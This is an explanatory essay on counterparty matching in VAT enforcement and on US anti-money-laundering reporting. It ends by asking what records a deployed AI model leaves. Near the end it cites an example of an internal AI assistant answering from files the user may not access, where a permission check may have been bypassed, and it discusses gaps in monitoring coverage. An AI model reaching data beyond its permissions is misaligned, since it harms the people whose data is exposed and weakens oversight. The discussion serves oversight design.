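A cloud company's bill can help an auditor because the cloud company wrote it separately from the developer, for its own purposes. Counterparty matching compares two parties' separate records of the same transaction to find discrepancies. Tax authorities have relied on it for decades to enforce value added tax (VAT), which more than 160 countries have introduced (Shah 2023, *Using Computerized Information to Enforce VAT*). Economists have tested how well the method works, including in an experiment on more than 400,000 firms.

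### The miller and the baker

Suppose the tax rate is 20% and a miller sells flour to a baker for 100. The miller adds 20 in tax and pays it to the government. The baker sells the bread for 250 and adds 50 in tax, claims back the 20 paid on the flour, and pays the government the remaining 30. The government receives 50 in all, the same as from a 20% sales tax on the bread, but the flour sale now appears in both the miller's and the baker's books.

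If the miller hides the sale and keeps the 20, the baker will still claim it back. An auditor who compares the two sets of books will find a claim for tax that the miller never paid. The miller could ask the baker to leave the purchase out of the books too, but the baker would then owe 50 instead of 30. The baker would lose exactly what the miller saves, so together they would gain nothing.

The check disappears when the baker sells the bread. Customers can't claim the tax back, so they have little reason to ask for a receipt. The baker can leave bread sold for 100 out of the books and keep the 20 in tax, and no other record will contradict the books. The flour supplier can then hide its sale too, because a baker who hides all the bread sales no longer needs an invoice for the flour.

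A firm that sells fake invoices can defeat the check even on sales between businesses. For a small fee, it gives the baker an invoice for another 100 of flour plus 20 in tax, though it has never owned any flour. The baker claims back the extra 20. If the firm also reports the sale, the two records agree, and the firm can close down before anyone collects the tax.

| What happens | Miller pays | Baker pays | Government receives | Do two records disagree? |
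|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 20 | 30 | 50 | No |
| Miller hides the flour sale | 0 | 30 | 30 | Yes |
| Both leave out the flour | 0 | 50 | 50 | No |
| Baker hides bread sold for 100 | 20 | 10 | 30 | No, there is only one record |
| Both hide everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | No, there are no records |
| Baker buys a fake invoice for 100 | 20 | 10 | 30 | Only if the fake firm doesn't report the sale |

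### Warning letters in Chile

The fraud that this double record prevents is hard to measure because it never happens. Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, measured it indirectly by working with Chile's tax authority to study about 445,000 firms, excluding the very largest. The authority sent letters to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, saying that it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. About 306,000 others received no letter.

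A firm frightened by the letter should correct its returns where it has been cheating. If the double record had already discouraged cheating on sales between businesses, the letter should have had more effect on reported sales to consumers.

The letter raised the median VAT payment by about 12%, an effect that faded over roughly 15 months. To find out which reported sales had changed, Pomeranz looked at 133,000 firms that sold to both businesses and consumers. The letter made these firms 1.33 percentage points more likely to report higher consumer sales than in the same month a year earlier. For sales to other businesses, the increase was only 0.12 points, which could easily have been chance.

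The letter probably caused the change in payments, because two other letters, one about new features on the authority's website and one praising Chile's high tax compliance, had little effect. The comparison between the two kinds of sales is less certain, because firms may have read the warning as applying specifically to shop sales. Pomeranz saw no sign of this when testing the wording on almost 100 firm representatives.

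A smaller experiment traced the effect from one firm to another. Pomeranz chose 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms whose returns looked suspicious. On average they reported sales of about two-thirds of their costs, and many had done so for a long time without going out of business. The authority warned half of them that an audit was coming, and later summoned them all. Because of delays and an earthquake, it audited only about 27%, but those firms' books identified 2,829 trading partners.

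Suppliers of the warned firms became 4.28 percentage points more likely to report higher VAT than a year earlier, compared with suppliers of the unwarned firms. Customers of the warned firms showed no significant change. This fits the example of the miller and the baker. A baker who expects an audit will insist on proper invoices for flour, which forces the miller to declare the sales. A café that buys the baker's bread gains from proper invoices because they let it claim back more tax.

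Chilean firms mostly kept their records in handwritten books, which the authority normally saw only during an audit. Receipts were numbered and the authority stamped them in advance, so a firm had to explain any missing ones. The suspicious firms were already subject to these rules before the warning, yet the rules seem to have done little to restrain them. Pomeranz therefore considers it misleading to call VAT "self-enforcing", as is common, because the records deter fraud only if firms believe somebody may check them. Even with audits, official estimates of VAT evasion in Chile after 1990 ranged from 12% to 27%.

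### Rewards for customers

The Brazilian state of São Paulo tried to create a second record for sales to consumers. Its programme rewards customers, partly through lotteries, for making sure that shops report their purchases. Customers can check whether a shop reported a sale and complain if it didn't. *Consumers as Tax Auditors* (Naritomi, 2019) estimates that the sales firms reported rose by at least 21% over four years. Tax revenue rose by 9.3% after the cost of the rewards.

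In principle, a shop could offer customers more than the state does. To use invented numbers, if hiding a sale saves the shop 20 in tax and the customer's reward is worth 4, the shop can offer a discount of 5 and still gain 15. But it would have to make this deal with many customers, any of whom might report it. Naritomi's results are consistent with firms finding such deals hard to conceal. The lottery also seems to have made the rewards more effective, because people overvalue a small chance of a large prize.

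Revenue rose less than sales partly because firms also reported more expenses, which customers had no way to check. Similarly, when China replaced a turnover tax on some service firms with VAT, reported sales and costs both rose by about 13%, according to VoxChina's *Does VAT Have Higher Tax Compliance Than a Turnover Tax?* The effect was much stronger among firms that sold to other businesses and was not significant among those that sold to consumers. Some of the extra costs were probably genuine, because firms now had a reason to ask for invoices.

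### Costs nobody could check

Ecuador's experience is more discouraging. To deduct their costs, firms there must list what they bought from each supplier. The tax authority can add up what customers report buying from a firm and compare the total with the firm's declared revenue. In 2011 and 2012 it did this on a large scale for the first time, also using data from sources such as customs and credit card companies. It then sent almost 8,000 notices asking firms to correct old corporate income tax returns.

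*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that in 24% of corporate returns, the firm had declared less revenue than other sources had reported. Only 10 to 20% of the firms that the tax authority notified filed a corrected return. Some notices never reached the right person, but most firms appear to have ignored them, which was fairly safe because the law limited prosecution.

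The firms that did respond were careful about how much they admitted. The first notices mentioned a discrepancy without giving its size, and firms that corrected their revenue added 36 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. When later notices gave the exact amount, firms added 93 cents, and 36% of those that filed corrections matched the authority's figure exactly. Because that figure was itself incomplete, some firms probably still had undisclosed revenue.

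Firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of revenue they added. For example, a firm that admitted to $100,000 of hidden revenue would typically report $96,000 of new costs, leaving $4,000 of extra profit. At Ecuador's 25% corporate tax rate, and ignoring its compulsory profit-sharing with employees, the firm would owe $1,000 in extra tax instead of $25,000. Firms most often put the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which are particularly hard to verify.

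Some of those costs may have been real. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that firms sometimes leave out real costs as well as revenue, because a small firm with a normal profit margin attracts less attention than a large one with a thin margin. Such a firm could report its real costs once the authority found the hidden revenue. But cost corrections that were almost as large as the new revenue, even when it came to hundreds of thousands of dollars, look more like an effort to keep the tax bill unchanged. If an authority can verify only one side of an account, firms may move their false entries to the other.

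### Invoice mills

The later ghost firm cases in Ecuador were harder because the false records came with a named supplier. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023) studied 811 fake firms that the tax authority had identified. Matching helped find them because a typical ghost firm filed no return, or reported very little income, while other firms listed it as a major supplier. The authority tried to visit or email each suspect, published the names of those it couldn't reach, and gave them a chance to prove they existed. About 7% of the original candidates turned out not to belong on the list.

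In 2015 more than 7,000 firms, or 4.7% of those that could have done so, claimed deductions for purchases from these ghosts. On average, ghosts made up 14% of those firms' purchases by value. The practice was more common among larger firms. Many of the invoices were for just under $5,000, and only payments above that amount had to go through a bank, which would have a record that money had changed hands.

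In 2016 the authority wrote to more than 1,500 of the firms that had used the ghost firms' invoices and told them to remove the deductions. Many didn't respond, but those that did raised their reported income tax by $20.6 million within three months. Once the authority had identified the ghost firms, sending the notices cost almost nothing. Pursuing the ghost firms themselves would have achieved little, because their registered owners might be shell companies, dead people or victims of identity theft, and a closed ghost firm could soon reappear under another name. Their clients were mostly established businesses that couldn't easily vanish, and there was no sign that the extra tax drove them out of business.

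Waseem (2020), in *Overclaimed Refunds, Undeclared Sales, and Invoice Mills*, found that Pakistan's fake firms, known as invoice mills, made 97% of their 2004 sales to exporters. Like most countries, Pakistan doesn't tax exports, so an exporter can ask the government to refund the VAT on its materials. An exporter can therefore get cash by reporting a false purchase.

Some of the false invoices began with real sales. Suppose a wholesaler sells yarn for 100 plus 15 in tax to a weaver who isn't registered for VAT and can't claim the 15 back. The wholesaler makes out the invoice to an exporter instead, directly or through a mill, and the exporter claims a refund for yarn it never bought. The wholesaler has declared the sale and paid the tax, so an auditor comparing the two returns would find nothing wrong. For several years Pakistan encouraged this by charging one to three percentage points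 more tax on sales to unregistered firms, which a wholesaler could avoid by naming a registered buyer.

Until 2008 the authority couldn't match an exporter's individual invoices with those of its suppliers. It could only check that the purchases an exporter claimed from a supplier didn't exceed the supplier's total sales. If a supplier had sales of 1,000, an exporter that had bought 100 from it could claim 600 and still pass the check.

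Waseem measured the fraud by comparing reported trade before and after a tax cut removed the reason for it. In July 2005 Pakistan cut the tax rate from 15% to zero for five exporting industries, including textiles and leather. Compared with other industries, their reported purchases fell by about a third and their reported exports by about a tenth. A tax cut should, if anything, have encouraged real trade, so much of the missing trade had probably existed only on paper. The published version of the study, Waseem (2023), estimates that these industries had evaded 31 to 46% of the VAT they should have paid. Invoice mills supplied the invoices for about two-fifths of the excess refunds.

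### When computers do the matching

Computers can check every invoice instead of a sample. China's Golden Tax Project introduced computer-generated invoices and linked the two sides of each transaction electronically. *Technological Adoption and Taxation* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) credits the project with about 13.7% of the growth in Chinese VAT between 1998 and 2007, mainly because firms exaggerated their deductions less.

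An earlier draft, *The Dynamic Effects of Computerizing VAT Invoices in China* (2023), examines large manufacturers and finds that the increase in tax was smaller in the long run because the firms' revenue declined. At least part of that decline seems to have come from lower production. Some firms had presumably stayed larger because evasion made them more profitable. *When Enforcement Goes Digital* (Waseem, 2025) reviews electronic invoicing and similar measures in rich and poor countries, and finds large gains in tax revenue but compliance costs that fall most heavily on small firms.

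Pakistan shows why better detection may not be enough. From 2008 its tax authority had software, CREST, that could compare invoices, look further up the supply chain, and check claims against customs and income tax records. But the law let officials use the results only against firms claiming refunds, which were mostly exporters. For a firm that sold within Pakistan, they had to begin an ordinary audit and then try to recover the money. Shah cites research in which audits recovered as little as 2% of what firms owed.

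Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a firm falsely claims 100 and has a 10% chance of being audited. Using that 2% and ignoring fines, the firm would repay 0.2 on average (100 × 0.1 × 0.02). If perfect matching raised the chance of an audit to 100%, the average repayment would still be only 2, so the firm would lose almost nothing by cheating.

In July 2013 Pakistan changed the law so that CREST could reject a domestic firm's suspicious claim as soon as it filed. The firm then had to prove that the invoice was genuine. Shah compared domestic firms with exporters, who had already faced this scrutiny, and found that claims fell by half overall, with falls of about 30% for manufacturers and 70% for other businesses. About 13% of the domestic firms active before the change stopped claiming, and three-quarters of those then reported no sales, which suggests that most of them had been fake.

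Shah also works for Pakistan's tax authority, which runs CREST. The fall in claims may overstate the fall in fraud, since some honest firms may have given up valid claims that were too much trouble to prove. Shah argues that firms could easily correct genuine errors, and estimates that the country's net VAT collection rose by at least 10%. Even if some of the lost claims were valid, the size of the response suggests that refusing to pay a doubtful claim deters more fraud than paying it and trying to recover the money.

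### India's attempt to match every invoice

India planned to match every business invoice when it introduced its goods and services tax, a form of VAT, in July 2017. Sellers would upload their invoices each month. The tax system would use these to draft a purchase return for each buyer, who could accept or correct the invoices and add any that were missing. The seller would then respond to the changes, and a third return would settle how much tax each firm owed.

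Many firms and the government's website could not handle the procedure. In November 2017 the government suspended the buyer's return and the final monthly return. Firms kept filing a simpler summary that declared the total credit they wanted, so a buyer could claim tax back before anyone had confirmed the seller's side of the transaction.

The government brought matching back in stages. From October 2019 it limited how far a buyer's claims could exceed the amounts suppliers had reported, and gradually reduced this margin. Since January 2022 buyers have been able to claim only for invoices their suppliers have reported. Larger firms must also register each invoice with a government portal when they issue it. A system introduced in October 2024 lets buyers accept or reject the invoices that suppliers attribute to them.

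Matching records makes it harder for a buyer to invent a purchase alone, but a firm that exists only to issue invoices can report the sale and supply the matching record. Indian tax officers still find large numbers of these firms. The new rules also make an honest buyer's tax credit depend on the supplier. A baker who has paid the miller 120, including 20 in tax, can lose the credit for that 20 because the miller forgot to file a return, or filed it and never paid the tax.

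In 2023 the Calcutta High Court considered such a case, brought by Suncraft Energy. Suncraft had invoices and had paid its supplier, including the tax, but some of the invoices were missing from the supplier's returns. State officials demanded the credit back. The court cancelled the demand and held that officials should first pursue the supplier, except in unusual circumstances such as collusion or the supplier's disappearance. Other Indian courts have been less sympathetic to buyers. With so many firms filing invoices, even a low error rate will produce many false alarms, so a rule that automatically penalises every mismatch will penalise honest firms.

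### Missing traders in the European Union

The European Union has capable tax authorities, but its rules on cross-border trade create an opportunity for fraud. A business selling to a business in another member country charges no VAT, and the buyer pays none at the border.

Suppose a Belgian company sells phones to a French trader for 1,000, free of tax. The trader sells them to a French wholesaler for 1,000 plus 200 in VAT, keeps the 200 and disappears. The wholesaler sells the phones back to the Belgian company, again free of tax, and asks the French government to refund the 200. The government refunds 200 that it never received. The companies can then send the same phones round again, which is why people call this carousel fraud. Ten rounds would cost the government 2,000.

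In this version the phones exist, the invoices are accurate and the wholesaler's claim matches the trader's sale. The wholesaler may even be innocent. But the trader disappears before the tax is due and never pays it.

One remedy is the reverse charge, which makes the buyer responsible for the tax. The wholesaler would owe the 200 and claim it back in the same return, so the trader would never hold the money. But if every sale between businesses worked this way, the government would collect all the tax from the final shop, whose customers have no reason to keep a matching record. Shah thinks rejecting suspicious claims immediately, as Pakistan does, would make the reverse charge unnecessary. That seems optimistic for the EU, where the evidence about one sale may be in another country.

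In March 2025 the EU adopted a reform called VAT in the Digital Age, which should bring that evidence together sooner. From July 2030, companies selling to businesses in other member countries will have to issue electronic invoices and send data on each sale to their tax authority. National authorities will share the data through a central system. They now rely largely on periodic summaries, which may arrive after a missing trader has closed.

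If the French trader planned to vanish after two months, officials who received reports within days could see that a new company was buying large numbers of phones. They would still have to act before it disappeared, and faster data won't help much if the official who notices the trader in France has to wait months for an answer from Belgium. The IMF's *How to Combat Value Added Tax Refund Fraud* (2023) emphasises cooperation between tax authorities in different countries, and with the courts, because the fraud is mainly a criminal matter.

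### Conditions for counterparty matching

Matching can expose a false record only when several conditions hold at once. One is that the two records must be independent. If one person controls both firms, a match shows only that this person has been consistent. Software can also weaken independence by copying the seller's figures into the buyer's return. A busy buyer may accept them without checking, and the records will then agree even if the figures are wrong.

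The parties must also have opposed interests in what the record contains. The Pakistani wholesaler and exporter could be strangers and still both gain from the same false invoice. A new surcharge, reward or exemption can change these interests, so an authority has to check who benefits each time it introduces one.

Both records must use the same unit and include enough detail to identify the transaction. VAT is well suited to this because an invoice has a number, a date and an amount of money. But an honest miller may record a sale on March 31 and an honest baker may record the delivery on April 1, so the authority needs rules for timing. Matching is much less useful for checking judgements. The miller and the baker can agree that the flour cost 100 without either recording whether it was fit to eat. Similarly, two companies could agree that a safety test took 500 hours of computing time,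 but that would reveal little about how good the test was.

Someone must know who the parties are, because a tax number is of little use if it belongs to a dead person. Stricter registration can help, perhaps with a visit to the premises or a deposit from new firms in trades where fraud is common, but it also delays honest people starting a business.

Finally, penalties have to reach someone who could have prevented the fraud. Penalising whichever party was easiest to find worked reasonably well in Ecuador, where many clients seem to have known that they were buying false invoices. That approach is much harder to justify when the buyer paid the tax in good faith and had no way to make the supplier pass it on.

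## Do reports get read and acted on? Evidence from financial reporting

VAT matching is most effective when software compares two invoices and rejects a doubtful claim. Many records can't be checked this way, so somebody has to read them and decide whether anything is wrong. American banks have sent the government such records for more than 50 years, mainly to help it catch money launderers.

### Cash reports and suspicious activity reports

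Banks must file a currency transaction report, or cash report, when somebody deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Casinos and money services businesses, such as money transmitters, must do the same. The report identifies the person who made the transaction and anyone that person was acting for. Filing doesn't require any suspicion of a crime, and most reports describe lawful business, such as a supermarket depositing its takings.

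A suspicious activity report depends on the bank's judgement. FinCEN (2025) explains in guidance issued with the banking regulators that a bank must file one if a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank has reason to suspect, for example, that the customer is trying to avoid a cash report, which is called structuring. A customer who deposits $9,500 on each of three days might be doing this. The bank normally has 30 days to file after it notices the facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. It must not tell the customer about the report.

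Both kinds of report go to a database run by FinCEN, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Police, prosecutors, tax investigators and regulators can search it. A report may start an investigation or help with one years later, but no one has to act on it. The table, from FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), shows how many reports FinCEN received in each year ending in September.

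| Reports filed, in millions | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Cash reports | 20.6 | 20.9 | 20.5 | 21.5 |

In 2025 that came to about 72,000 reports a day. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million suspicious activity reports for the calendar year, but also calls it a record. Banks, savings associations and credit unions filed just over half of them.

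### How many cash reports investigators open

*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that institutions filed about 167 million cash transaction reports between fiscal years 2014 and 2023, and that law enforcement agencies opened only 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal. Even among the reports from 2014, which had been available the longest, investigators had opened only 7.6% by the end of 2023.

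Some agencies copy the reports into their own systems, and the 5.4% figure excludes those systems. When GAO included them for 2023, it found that agencies had opened less than 3% of the decade's reports that year. All these figures only approximate how many reports agencies read, because an investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none, or learn enough from a page of search results without opening any.

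Investigators opened nearly 10% of recent reports from money services businesses in 2023 but less than 3% of those from banks and similar institutions. They also showed little interest in reports involving petrol stations and food shops. Banks can exempt some low-risk business customers, but large and regional banks told GAO that they seldom did, because an exemption took more work and carried more legal risk than filing the reports. Regulators have never adjusted the $10,000 reporting threshold, set in 1972, for inflation. An adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90%.

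But the other 90% or more may still be useful, because investigators mostly use the database as an archive, entering a suspect's name to see what comes up. Nobody in 2014 could have known which of that year's reports would name someone who became a suspect in 2023. In GAO's survey, 96% of agencies with direct access used cash reports, and 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions.

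The same survey found that 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and that 64% could have done so about as efficiently. This suggests that Congress could raise the threshold without much harm to most investigations. Police officials counter, with good reason, that the threshold leads criminals to split up their deposits, which banks then notice. Banks reported more than 900,000 instances a year of suspected splitting, known as structuring. With a threshold of $30,000, a criminal could deposit $25,000 at once without triggering a cash report or needing to split the money.

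### What the reports add to prosecutions

FinCEN also publishes figures on results. In fiscal year 2025, the FBI arrested 5,957 people whom it could link to either kind of report or to other reports under the same law, and 2,795 people with such links were convicted. About 89% of the investigations that the Internal Revenue Service's criminal division opened had at least one report about the main suspect. Over three years, the conviction rate was 98% in cases that had such reports and that the division recommended for prosecution.

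These figures probably exaggerate what the reports achieve. Banks file more than 20 million cash reports a year, so many people who run a cash business will appear in one whether or not they have committed a crime. A link between a report and an investigation also doesn't show that the report helped, or even that it came first. And FinCEN gives no conviction rate for similar cases without reports, so it isn't clear whether 98% is unusually high.

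A better measure is the share of investigations that began with a report. For the tax agency's criminal division, that share was 11.7% in 2025. Suspicious activity reports started roughly 10% of all its investigations, and cash reports started about 1%. GAO gives an earlier average of 35 cases a year that began with cash reports, which is roughly one case for every 600,000 reports, given about 20 million cash reports a year. Cash reports seem far more useful for adding to a case than for starting one.

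Few agencies could provide even this much information, since only about 13% of those in GAO's survey tracked their use of cash reports. An earlier study, GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), found that agencies usually don't record whether suspicious transaction reports were useful, so FinCEN can't tell banks which ones helped. Bank staff might write hundreds of reports without learning whether anyone read them.

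FinCEN gets quicker results when a victim reports the crime. Its Rapid Response Program helps victims of online fraud recover their money. In fiscal year 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in losses, and FinCEN's partners froze half of that money and returned $95.5 million to victims. A victim knows which payment to stop, whereas a bank looking for money launderers has to find them among millions of honest customers. The hospital in the invented AI case would also know by morning that something was wrong, and could give the developer a time and a network address to search for.

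### A million false alarms

When almost all transactions are honest, even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that banks process a billion transactions, of which 10,000 are criminal. A screen that catches 90% of the criminal ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others produces 9,000 true alerts (10,000 × 0.9) and about a million false ones (999,990,000 × 0.001), so fewer than one alert in 100 is genuine.

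If checking an alert takes half an hour, checking them all takes about 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 280 people at 1,800 hours each. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Screen | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches every criminal transaction | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 9,000 | 100,000 | 8% |
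| Original, plus a second check of each alert | 8,100 | 10,000 | 45% |

The second check in the last row keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. It helps so much because it uses different information from the original screen. If it looked for the same warning signs again, most of the false alerts would pass both times. A bank might therefore screen for unusual payments first and then ask the customer where the money came from.

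An AI developer looking for hackers among its users would have the same problem, since most people who ask a model about network security have honest reasons. The developer could suspend every account its software flagged, but nearly all of them would belong to innocent customers. If staff reviewed each flagged account first, they would probably reach the real attacker too late.

### When fines produce too many reports

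Banks have little reason to reduce false alarms if regulators punish them only for missing a crime. In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006; journal version 2011) used a mathematical model to show how heavy fines can make reports less useful.

In the model, a bank can pay to examine a transfer for a warning sign, which is informative but sometimes wrong. The bank then decides whether to report the transfer, but it can't convey in the report how suspicious the transfer is. The government investigates some transfers and fines the bank if it proves that an unreported one was money laundering. It never fines the bank for reporting an innocent customer.

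Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 transfers are criminal and that the warning sign is right 80% of the time. The bank sees the sign on 80 criminal transfers and 180 innocent ones. If it reports those 260, about 31% of its reports are correct. The other 740 transfers include 20 criminal ones, so each has about a 2.7% chance of being criminal.

Suppose also that a report costs the bank $50 and that the government uncovers 10% of unreported laundering. If the fine is $10,000, leaving out one of the 740 costs the bank an expected $27 (0.027 × 0.1 × $10,000). That is less than the $50 cost of a report, so the bank leaves all 740 out. If the fine is $30,000, the expected cost rises to $81 and the bank reports all 1,000 transfers. Only 10% of those reports are correct, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing.

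The bank starts to report everything once the fine exceeds c ÷ (b × i), where c is the cost of a report, b is the chance that a transfer without a warning sign is criminal, and i is the chance that the government uncovers unreported laundering. In the example, this threshold is about $18,500.

A fine can also be too low. If examining a transfer costs $20, examining them all and reporting the 260 suspicious ones costs an average of $33 per transfer. Doing so reduces the expected fine per transfer by 0.8% of the full fine (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1). The bank therefore won't do this unless the fine is at least $4,125. If the fine is between $4,125 and $18,500, the bank examines every transfer and reports only the suspicious ones.

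Takáts concludes that a government should lower fines when laundering becomes more harmful, because it will already be investigating more, which makes a bank more likely to be caught. If i doubles to 20% in the example, the upper limit falls to about $9,250, so a $10,000 fine that worked well before now makes the bank report everything.

Takáts also suggests charging banks a fee for each report, or promising not to fine banks with a good reporting record for some period. A fee of $50 in the example would double the cost of a report and raise the upper limit to about $37,000. A regulator could then keep the $30,000 fine without receiving a report on every transfer. But banks would probably object to paying for information that the law requires them to provide.

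The American evidence for the model is suggestive but weak. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Fines increased too, while prosecutions for money laundering fell after 1999. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports defensively, whether or not the transactions were suspicious. But prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001, and nobody could measure how much laundering there was.

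The model also fits reports that are read as they arrive better than reports that are stored and searched later. An analyst who reads new reports loses time to every useless one. An investigator who searches for a suspect's name loses much less, because most of the useless reports don't come up in the search. A real report also includes a written account in which the bank can explain how worried it is.

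### Conflicting evidence from Italy

Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) at the Bank of Italy tested whether pressure from regulators lowers the quality of reports. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* compares banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not inspect. Inspected banks filed more reports afterwards, mainly when the inspection led to some action against them. They filed more high-risk reports as well as more low-quality ones.

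This is encouraging, but the action could be anything from a critical letter to a fine, so the study doesn't show what a very large fine would do. The researchers worked for the two authorities that carried out the inspections, the Bank of Italy and its financial intelligence unit. The results may still be right, but that is a reason to want outsiders to confirm them.

Outside researchers reached a less favourable conclusion. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) covers 2009 to 2012, after Italy began asking banks to use their own judgement about risk instead of following standard criteria. It concludes that false alarms probably increased and that banks missed fewer criminal transactions. The researchers inferred the fall in missed transactions from a model, because nobody can count the laundering that banks failed to notice.

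Both studies could be right. Suppose a bank used to file 100 reports, of which 20 were useful, and now files 200, of which 30 are useful. The authorities have ten more useful reports, but the useful share has fallen from 20% to 15%. They are better off only if they have enough staff to find the extra ten.

### TD Bank and the transactions nobody screened

A bank can also monitor too little. On October 10, 2024, FinCEN penalised TD Bank, which also pleaded guilty to criminal charges. For several years the bank had left most of its transactions outside its automatic monitoring. The FinCEN penalty was one of only three the agency issued in fiscal year 2025, and it made up nearly all of their combined value of more than $1.3 billion.

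Gaps in coverage are hard to see from the reports themselves. Suppose the banks in the earlier example screened only a tenth of their billion transactions. They would catch about 900 criminal transactions instead of 9,000, and would have 100,000 false alerts instead of a million. The share of alerts that were genuine would stay the same. The compliance departments would cost less and keep up more easily, and a regulator who judged them by their backlogs might think they were doing well.

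To find the gap, an inspector would have to start from the bank's full list of transactions and check which ones the software examined. One law enforcement agency told GAO that a lack of cash reports can also help show whether a bank's controls are adequate. To check whether an AI developer had monitored every request, an inspector would similarly need the total number of requests from an independent source, such as the computers that ran the model.

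Large penalties seem justified when a bank knowingly leaves out most of its business. Takáts's model doesn't contradict this, because it concerns banks that examine a transfer and then must make a difficult judgement. A regulator could penalise gaps in coverage heavily and be more lenient about honest mistakes about particular transactions.

### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have been moving in roughly that direction. In October 2025, FinCEN told banks that a transaction near the $10,000 threshold isn't suspicious by itself, and that they needn't separately review whether the activity had continued after each report. In April 2026, it proposed rules that would judge banks more by results. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026), Treasury officials complained that the existing system too often measures success by the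 volume of policies, procedures and reports. But Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) notes that the proposal wouldn't change the basic structure of banks' required programmes.

The Federal Reserve followed in July with a similar proposal to concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). In August FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, its largest such penalty against a broker-dealer. If banks can't tell in advance which failures regulators will consider serious, they may go on reporting too much.

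Congress is considering higher thresholds. A House bill would raise the threshold for cash reports to $30,000 and one of the thresholds for suspicious activity reports from $5,000 to $10,000. A committee approved the bill 30 to 24 and sent it to the full House in March, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The STREAMLINE Act, a Senate bill, would also raise the cash threshold to $30,000 (McGuireWoods, *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations*, 2025). GAO reports that FinCEN once calculated that doubling both thresholds would have reduced banks' cash reports by 65% in 2018 but their suspicious activity reports by only 21%.

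Higher thresholds would help small banks most. Compliance with these laws took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks that GAO examined in 2018, and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Fewer reports would leave most of the cost in place, because reporting accounted for 28% of compliance costs on average. Checking customers' identities accounted for another 29%.

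The reforms could also make some investigations harder. In its October guidance, FinCEN confirmed that banks don't have to record why they decided against filing a suspicious activity report. This saves work and removes one reason for banks to file defensively, since writing a short report may be easier than explaining at length why they didn't file. But if an employee takes a bribe to ignore a suspicious customer, there may be no record of the decision. Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail for AI would instead record every waiver.

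In August, FinCEN also permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to it. An investigator who finds a shell company in a bank's report may now have more trouble learning who controls the company. Pakistan and Ecuador had similar trouble with fake firms in their tax records.

FinCEN has also expanded reporting in a few places. Since September, money services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico have had to report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000, under an order that runs until March 2027. When FinCEN renewed the order, it narrowed the coverage from whole counties to particular ZIP codes. Temporary local rules like this may produce more useful information than a low national threshold, provided the authorities know where to look.

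### One database, or questions to each firm

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) went further than FinCEN and set out to collect a record of every order in the US stock and options markets. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, and investigators had to piece together what had happened from the records of many exchanges and brokers. The SEC then ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database that follows each order from the customer through any changes to its cancellation or final trade.

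With such a database, a regulator can put events from several exchanges in order without first asking each one for its files. That would help in another crash, or when a trader places orders on one exchange to mislead people on another. But brokers didn't start reporting to the database until about ten years after the crash. Critics objected to the government gathering information about millions of investors who weren't suspected of anything, and warned that the data would attract hackers. The industry also fought over the cost, and in 2025 a federal appeals court set aside the SEC's arrangement for dividing it between exchanges and brokers.

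An alternative is to leave the records with the firms and ask for them when needed. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, investigators with credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering can ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for particular suspects. In fiscal year 2025, investigators made 1,065 requests about 6,883 suspects, and nearly 14,000 institutions took part. The institutions reported 64,259 matches, or about nine per suspect. These searches can find customers whom a bank's own monitoring missed, because the bank must know whose accounts it holds even if it never examined their payments.

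This approach exposes far fewer innocent people's records, but it is slower for investigators. In GAO's survey, only 25% of agencies said they could have used these requests instead of cash reports with similar efficiency. The requests also require a suspect, so they can't reveal a crime that nobody has noticed.

AI developers could answer similar requests about an account or a model version. After the June attack, police could ask the software company which account had connected to the hospital, and then ask the developer which other companies' services the same person had used. The false name would make the second search difficult, but a payment card or network address might still produce a match. Neither company would have to send the government every customer's conversations, but both would have to keep their logs until the police asked.

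## What can be recorded about a deployed AI model?

If the police ask the two companies about the June attack, the answers will depend on what the companies chose to record. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, says that a record of each user's request and the model's answer is a mere transcript, though many teams consider it an audit trail. In its example, an employee asks an internal assistant about executives' pay, and the assistant answers correctly from files the employee has no right to see. The transcript doesn't show which files the assistant opened, whether a permission check ran, or whether someone had bypassed the check.

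### Seven records of one attack

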